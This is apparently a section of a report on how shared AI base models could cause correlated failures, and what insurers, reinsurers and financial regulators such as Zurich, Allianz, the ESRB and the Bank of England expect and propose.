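The record therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only monthly probabilities above about 6%, a rate at which a catastrophe would be more likely than not within a year. It also does little to distinguish between much lower values. The chance of a clean record is 95% if π is 0.1% and 62% if π is 1%, so a clean record raises the odds of the lower value relative to the higher one by a factor of only about 1.5.

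The 48 months are also not equally informative, because far fewer firms let AI agents act without supervision in 2023. A month without a catastrophe that year is therefore weak evidence about a month in 2026. If only the last 12 months are comparable, the upper limit on π rises to 22%. Even one catastrophe in 48 months would be compatible with values of π from 0.05% to 11%.

Before November 2025, Cloudflare had gone more than six years without an outage that stopped most of its core traffic. Seventy-two months without one would have put the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of such an outage at 4.1% a month. A second global outage came 17 days after the November one, though it was smaller and might not have counted under the same definition. At 4.1% a month, the chance of another outage within 17 days would be only about 2% if outages were independent. Both outages involved the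 same weakness, the instant spread of configuration changes, which Cloudflare had not yet removed everywhere when the second occurred.

More incident data would help only if it linked each failure to the underlying base model. Toups and colleagues did not know which models or training data the commercial systems used, or which organisations had deployed them. Duke's 2026 log lists the AI companies but not the model versions its services were using. Anthropic's February 2026 notice identifies two models but doesn't give the number of customers who lost service or kept it.

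## What insurers and financial authorities expect

Insurers that cover AI failures must set prices, and financial authorities must decide how much capital those insurers need to pay claims, before anyone has a record long enough to show how often AI systems fail together. Their judgement counts as evidence because insurers see claims that never reach the news and lose money if they price a risk too low.

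The expectations of insurers and financial authorities are weaker evidence than measurements. Claims records contain very little about near-total failures, so they rely on interviews, surveys and scenarios. Insurers also have commercial reasons to stress the danger, since a warning can help to sell a policy, justify a higher premium or support a request for government help. An insurer that already sells a lot of AI cover has a reason to play the danger down.

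### Accumulation

Insurers use the term "accumulation" for the risk that one event could trigger claims on many policies. For floods, an insurer can use a map to limit the number of houses it covers in one valley. Failures caused by a shared base model are not confined to a geographic area. Business Quarter points out that one AI weakness can concentrate claims even when the insured businesses operate in different markets.

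A single large loss is easier to bear because the policy caps the insurer's payment. Allianz Commercial, which insures large companies, estimates that a lawsuit over a truck crash involving a faulty driver-assistance system could cost the insurance industry about $100 million (Hinton, 2026, *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*). An insurer can plan for a loss of that size and pass part of it to a reinsurer.

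Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies that each pay up to $1 million, and each has a 1% chance of a full claim in a year. If the claims are independent, they cost the insurer about $100 million a year in total, and rarely more than $130 million. If one flaw makes every customer claim, the total is $10 billion. Limits on individual policies cap the loss from each customer but don't protect the insurer when all of them claim at once.

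In a smaller portfolio of 100 policies, each policy has a 2% chance of a $1 million claim in a year, so the insurer expects to pay $2 million. EU rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5% of years. The table shows how the required capital changes when only the dependence between claims varies and the expected cost stays at $2 million.

| Dependence between claims | Funds needed to survive 99.5% of years | Average cost in the worst 0.5% of years |
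|---|---|---|
| None | $6 million | $7 million |
| A shock once in 100 years, in which every policy claims | $100 million | $100 million |
| A shock once in 100 years, in which each policy has a 50% chance of a claim | $50 million | $54 million |
| A shock once in 250 years, in which every policy claims | $7 million | $81 million |
| A beta model with the same pairwise correlation as the row above | $42 million | $53 million |

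Beyond the $2 million it expects to pay in claims, the insurer needs $4 million of capital if claims are independent and $98 million if a total shock comes once a century. If investors want a 10% return on that capital, the shock raises the price of a policy from $24,000 to $118,000, ignoring other costs. Increasing the number of policies to 1,000 lowers the funds needed per policy from $60,000 to $32,000 if claims are independent, but with the once-a-century shock they stay at $1 million.

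The last two rows have the same expected cost and the same event correlation of 0.20. The 99.5% rule makes the common-shock portfolio look much safer because the shock, which would cost the insurer $100 million, is slightly rarer than the once-in-200-years losses the rule covers. Raising the chance of the shock from once in 250 years to once in 100 multiplies the required funds by 14, and no insurer has the records to tell those two rates apart.

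Reinsurance adds a legal difficulty, because the payout can depend on whether claims caused by the same flaw count as one event. Suppose a reinsurer agrees to pay whatever an event costs above $20 million, and one flaw leads to 500 claims of $100,000 each over a year. The reinsurer pays $30 million if the claims count as one event under the contract, and nothing if they count as 500 events.

A Microsoft outage on Friday 13 November 2026 gave the industry a partial test. Outlook and Teams were down for more than 12 hours, disrupting businesses and governments around the world (*Hours-Long Microsoft Outage Disrupts Businesses, Governments Globally*, Insurance Journal, 2026). Three days later, *Global Microsoft outage losses will be less than £75m* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reported an estimate from CyberCube, a company that models cyber risk, that insured losses would probably be below $100 million,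 with a cautious upper bound of $350 million.

Even a worldwide failure of a shared supplier can cost insurers little. Many policies pay for lost business only after a waiting period of several hours, and staff without email can still telephone. Insured losses also exclude the losses firms bear themselves. An email outage is mild compared with thousands of agents making the same wrong payments, which might go unnoticed for 12 hours.

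### The Zurich and St. Gallen study

The most detailed statement of insurers' views is a study that Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published on 23 November 2026, based on interviews held between July and September. It distinguishes concentration (a common provider, model or infrastructure) from correlation (separate systems that fail alike). The distinction matters for accumulation because insurers can ask customers about concentration, but customers cannot report correlation they don't know about.

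Cueto describes the study's four risk zones, which depend on how well people understand a risk and how widely its losses could spread:

- The first zone contains limited, understandable losses, which existing insurance can in principle cover.
- The second contains risks with identifiable causes that can hit many companies at once.
- The third contains errors that are hard to understand, where it is unclear who is liable or how the system reached its decision.
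- The fourth contains systemic risks whose scale and causes hardly anyone can determine in advance.

A provider outage belongs in the second zone because an insurer can list the customers who would lose service and use past outages to roughly estimate π, the chance of the shock in the common-shock model. A hidden flaw in a foundation model's judgement belongs in the fourth, since the insurer may know neither π nor the share of customers affected. Risks can move between zones as adoption, controls and the ability to recover change.

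The study treats insurability as a test of whether a risk is still manageable. It lists rising premiums, lower coverage limits, more exclusions and stricter documentation requirements as possible early warnings. These signs are easy to observe, but they reflect what insurers fear rather than what has happened. Premiums can also rise because insurers have lost money on unrelated business.

For the largest losses, the study suggests that public-private schemes may be necessary, citing those for natural catastrophes and terrorism as general examples. In one common design, private insurers pay up to a threshold and the government pays the rest. If the insurer in the example paid only the first $20 million, the capital it needs for the once-a-century case would fall from $98 million to $18 million. A government can borrow after a disaster and spread the cost over many years. But if firms pay the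 same for this protection whichever base model they use, they have no reason to avoid the most popular one.

One weakness of the study as evidence is that 36 of the 50 people interviewed were Zurich executives, who share an employer and probably much of their information. Assuming a correlation of 0.3 between their errors of judgement, their 36 opinions would be about as informative as three independent ones, and interviewing more of their colleagues would have added little.

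The study's other weakness is commercial interest, which doesn't make its reasoning wrong but means it is not an outside check on the industry. Zurich Insurance Group's *How do we navigate a safe AI transformation* describes the company as both a user of AI and an underwriter of AI risks. Zurich also runs an AI laboratory with ETH Zurich and St. Gallen's Institute of Management & Strategy. The lab's aims include speeding up the development of AI tools for insurance, according to the University of St. Gallen's *Zurich Insurance Group launches AI Lab together with the University of St.Gallen*. Karolin Frankenberger, the St. Gallen professor who commented on the study, had earlier welcomed the university's collaboration with the company in a company release (Zurich Insurance Group, 2025).

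### Warnings from Aon, Allianz and the Geneva Association

Aon, a large insurance broker, issued a similar warning ten days before Zurich did. Visavadia (2026), in *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*, reports that Aon is concerned about failures at major technology providers. Aon earns money by advising on and arranging insurance, so it has a commercial interest too.

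Allianz Commercial, also in November 2026, reported that it was tracking AI-related claims worth millions of euros, but that AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers. In Allianz's yearly survey of business risks, however, AI rose from tenth place to second. These figures come from LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026), which reproduces the company's announcement.

Allianz attributes the gap to insurers recording many AI losses as cyber, product liability or directors' liability claims. Hinton adds that, according to the report, most insurers are not yet set up to track claims caused by AI. This is plausible, and it matters for accumulation because an insurer that files claims from one faulty model under three headings may not see that they have the same cause. But the size of these hidden losses is unknown, so their existence alone does not show that the total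 is large.

The rest of Allianz's evidence concerns the number of incidents, not whether they happen together. An MIT project that Allianz cites counted 179 AI incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025. The count would rise even if failures were independent, as more firms adopted AI and more journalists wrote about it. Many of the lawsuits in the report concern companies that overstated their use of AI to investors, and these cost insurers money even when no model fails.

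Allianz uses the term AI-dependency loss for cases in which AI doesn't cause the failure but makes it more expensive. In one claim, an outage hit a large retailer's supply chain platform, on which AI handled forecasts, stock and warehouse work. The distribution centres switched to paper, picked the wrong products and fell behind. According to Hinton, Michael Daum, who leads Allianz Commercial's AI claims centre, says dependence on AI contributed more to the loss than the outage itself. If many retailers come to rely on AI in this way, an ordinary cloud outage will cost more than past outages did, even though it is no more likely.

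The report covers shared models only briefly. Allianz's Michael Bruch warns that "an issue with one model could become a worldwide issue". His warning follows from the way firms use models, but it includes no estimate of how often this might happen.

The Geneva Association, an international research body for the insurance industry, surveyed 600 people who help choose insurance for companies in six countries (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025, *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*). More than 90% saw a need for cover against AI risks, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. An extra 10% might cover independent failures, but it would fall far short of paying for the capital in the example, where the once-a-century shock raised the price almost fivefold.

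Jia and colleagues also compared AI risks with a standard list of conditions for insurability. The worst problems were the sizes of the largest possible loss and the average loss, and insurers' difficulty in checking how customers use and control AI. The survey gave some support to the last of these, because firms that used generative AI heavily, or had already suffered serious failures, were more interested in cover. An insurer that bases its price on the average firm's risk could therefore attract customers with above-average risk, much as banks selected the riskiest securities that would still pass the rating agencies' tests.

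The Geneva Association's report is also not wholly independent of Zurich's, because Eling is a professor at St. Gallen, though at a different institute.

### Exclusions, limits and wording

Insurers have not settled on one response. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) found that AI exclusions were spreading through American policies for general liability and professional errors. Two months earlier, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies did not mention AI and that the market had no clear standard. In cyber insurance, QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing wording applied to AI instead of excluding it, according to a Reuters report that Cueto cites.

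These accounts are compatible because they cover different kinds of insurance, and because exclusions can spread quickly while most policies still don't mention AI. Jia and colleagues describe other approaches, including existing policies extended to cover AI losses up to a low limit (a sublimit), policies written only for AI, and parametric cover, which pays a preset amount when a specified failure occurs.

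The choice affects how much a common shock costs the insurer. The table applies five approaches to the portfolio of 100 policies when one shock causes every customer a $1 million loss.

| Approach | What the insurer pays |
|---|---|
| Exclusion of AI losses | Nothing, if courts uphold it |
| No mention of AI | Anything from nothing to $100 million |
| Wording that clearly includes AI | $100 million |
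| Sublimit of $100,000 for AI | $10 million |
| Parametric payment of $50,000 | $5 million, if the failure meets the definition |

Policies that don't say whether they cover AI failures can create their own accumulation of risk, in addition to any flaw the customers' models share. If 100 policies use the same standard clause, one court ruling on that clause can make insurers pay on all 100.

Parametric cover makes the worst case easy to calculate, but it also makes claims more dependent on one another. If the trigger is a six-hour outage of one model, every policyholder using that model qualifies at the same moment, including those that lost almost nothing.

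Exclusions and sublimits protect the insurer but do not make joint failure less likely. With the sublimit, the hundred firms would bear $90 million of the $100 million themselves, possibly in the same week. An exclusion can still help if it leads firms to prepare a fallback. It can also hide the problem, because uninsured losses never enter the claims records that insurers hope to learn from.

### The financial authorities

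The European Systemic Risk Board monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the board's scientific advisory committee, ranks eleven features of AI by how much they could worsen such threats. The difficulty of monitoring AI comes first, concentration among a few providers second, and model uniformity third.

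Cecchetti and colleagues argue that financial firms using agents built on a few foundation models will have similar exposures and react to bad news in similar ways. If the firms borrowed heavily to take their positions, these similar reactions push prices further. Simulated markets have shown a version of this when every trader reads the same false comments. On concentration, Cecchetti and colleagues argue that the cost of building a large model keeps new providers out, while the cost of switching makes it hard for customers to leave a provider in trouble.

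AI models may also predict rare disasters badly because they learn from past data. In a policy note based on the report, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues cite research on many firms relying on similar estimates of such risks. News that the estimates are wrong can lead everyone to sell at once, even before any disaster occurs. A shared error about risk became a common shock in this way in 2007, when investors lost confidence in mortgage securities.

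The report supports its proposed mechanisms with reasoning rather than measurements, and its ranking is a judgement. It acknowledges that the implications of AI for systemic risk "remain poorly understood".

In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies, listed dependence on a few outside providers and correlated market behaviour among the main AI-related vulnerabilities. In October 2025, it found that most authorities had only begun to monitor these vulnerabilities and lacked comparable data. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that a weakness in widely used models could cause many firms to misjudge the same risk. It also warned about reliance on a small number of AI providers that firms could not quickly replace.

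These bodies read one another's reports and reason from the same financial crisis, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be. The authorities also emphasize similar models as a source of herding, whereas in experiments at the Federal Reserve, AI agents followed one another less than people did.

### Which proposals would reveal the chance of near-total failure

Zurich recommends that organisations map their use of AI beyond their direct suppliers. According to Hinton, CyberCube has matched types of AI events to the types of insurance policy they could trigger, and leaves each insurer to fill in its own details. In a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in November 2024, the three most common providers made up 44% of the outside model providers that financial firms named.

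A map of this kind mainly counts shared suppliers. If it shows that 700 of the thousand assistants run on one model, an insurer knows that a total failure of that model would hit 700 customers. The map does not show whether to expect such a failure once in ten years or once in a thousand. It would also miss rival models with the same weaknesses, unless someone tested how similarly they behave. But without the map, an insurer cannot limit its exposure to any one model or recognise afterwards which claims came from the same failure.

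Stress tests go further by assuming that the failure has happened. Blier-Wong's review of insurance models distinguishes between scenarios drawn from a probability distribution, which can give the chance of a loss, and scenarios without probabilities, which show only how large a loss could be. A test of losing a provider is the second kind, so it would show the damage from a near-total failure but not its likelihood. CoVaR has the same limit.

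Zurich recommends that each organisation check whether it can keep critical activities running, override AI decisions or switch to an alternative. If many firms rely on the same fallback, a joint test would reveal an overload that separate tests will miss. An authority could run a joint test because it can require many firms to take part on the same day. The test should also include a scenario in which the model keeps running but gives wrong answers, since an outage test won't show whether anyone would notice the errors.

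Cecchetti and colleagues consider new capital and liquidity requirements the most urgent task. Extra capital would help firms survive a joint failure, but setting the amount requires an estimate of π. A rule based only on the 99.5% level could miss the danger, as it did in the example of a once-in-250-years shock. Cecchetti and colleagues also think that concentration and model uniformity may need changes beyond the present capital framework. They propose that AI providers bear part of the losses, which would give providers a reason to prevent shocks but would not help estimate how likely shocks are.

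Oversight of critical third parties could reveal more about π than the other proposals. In Britain, the Treasury can designate suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Since January 2025, regulators' rules have required designated suppliers to report serious incidents and to test whether their services would survive severe disruption. The EU has a similar regime. Designation alone only adds another count of important suppliers, so the value of this oversight for estimating π depends on whether supervisors also ask providers to report near misses.

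Suppose a provider releases updates in stages, and ten defective updates a year reach the first group of customers. The provider catches nine there, and one goes on to a larger group. If the next check also catches nine in ten, a defective update will reach every customer about once in ten years. Supervisors could make this estimate from a few years of the provider's records, without waiting for a disaster. But it would cover only updates, not jailbreaks or flaws in the model from the start.

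Financial supervisors may not be able to get such records from the companies that matter most, because the main AI developers are outside their authority, as Cecchetti and colleagues point out. A supervisor that depends on what companies choose to report may repeat the experience with complex derivatives before 2007.
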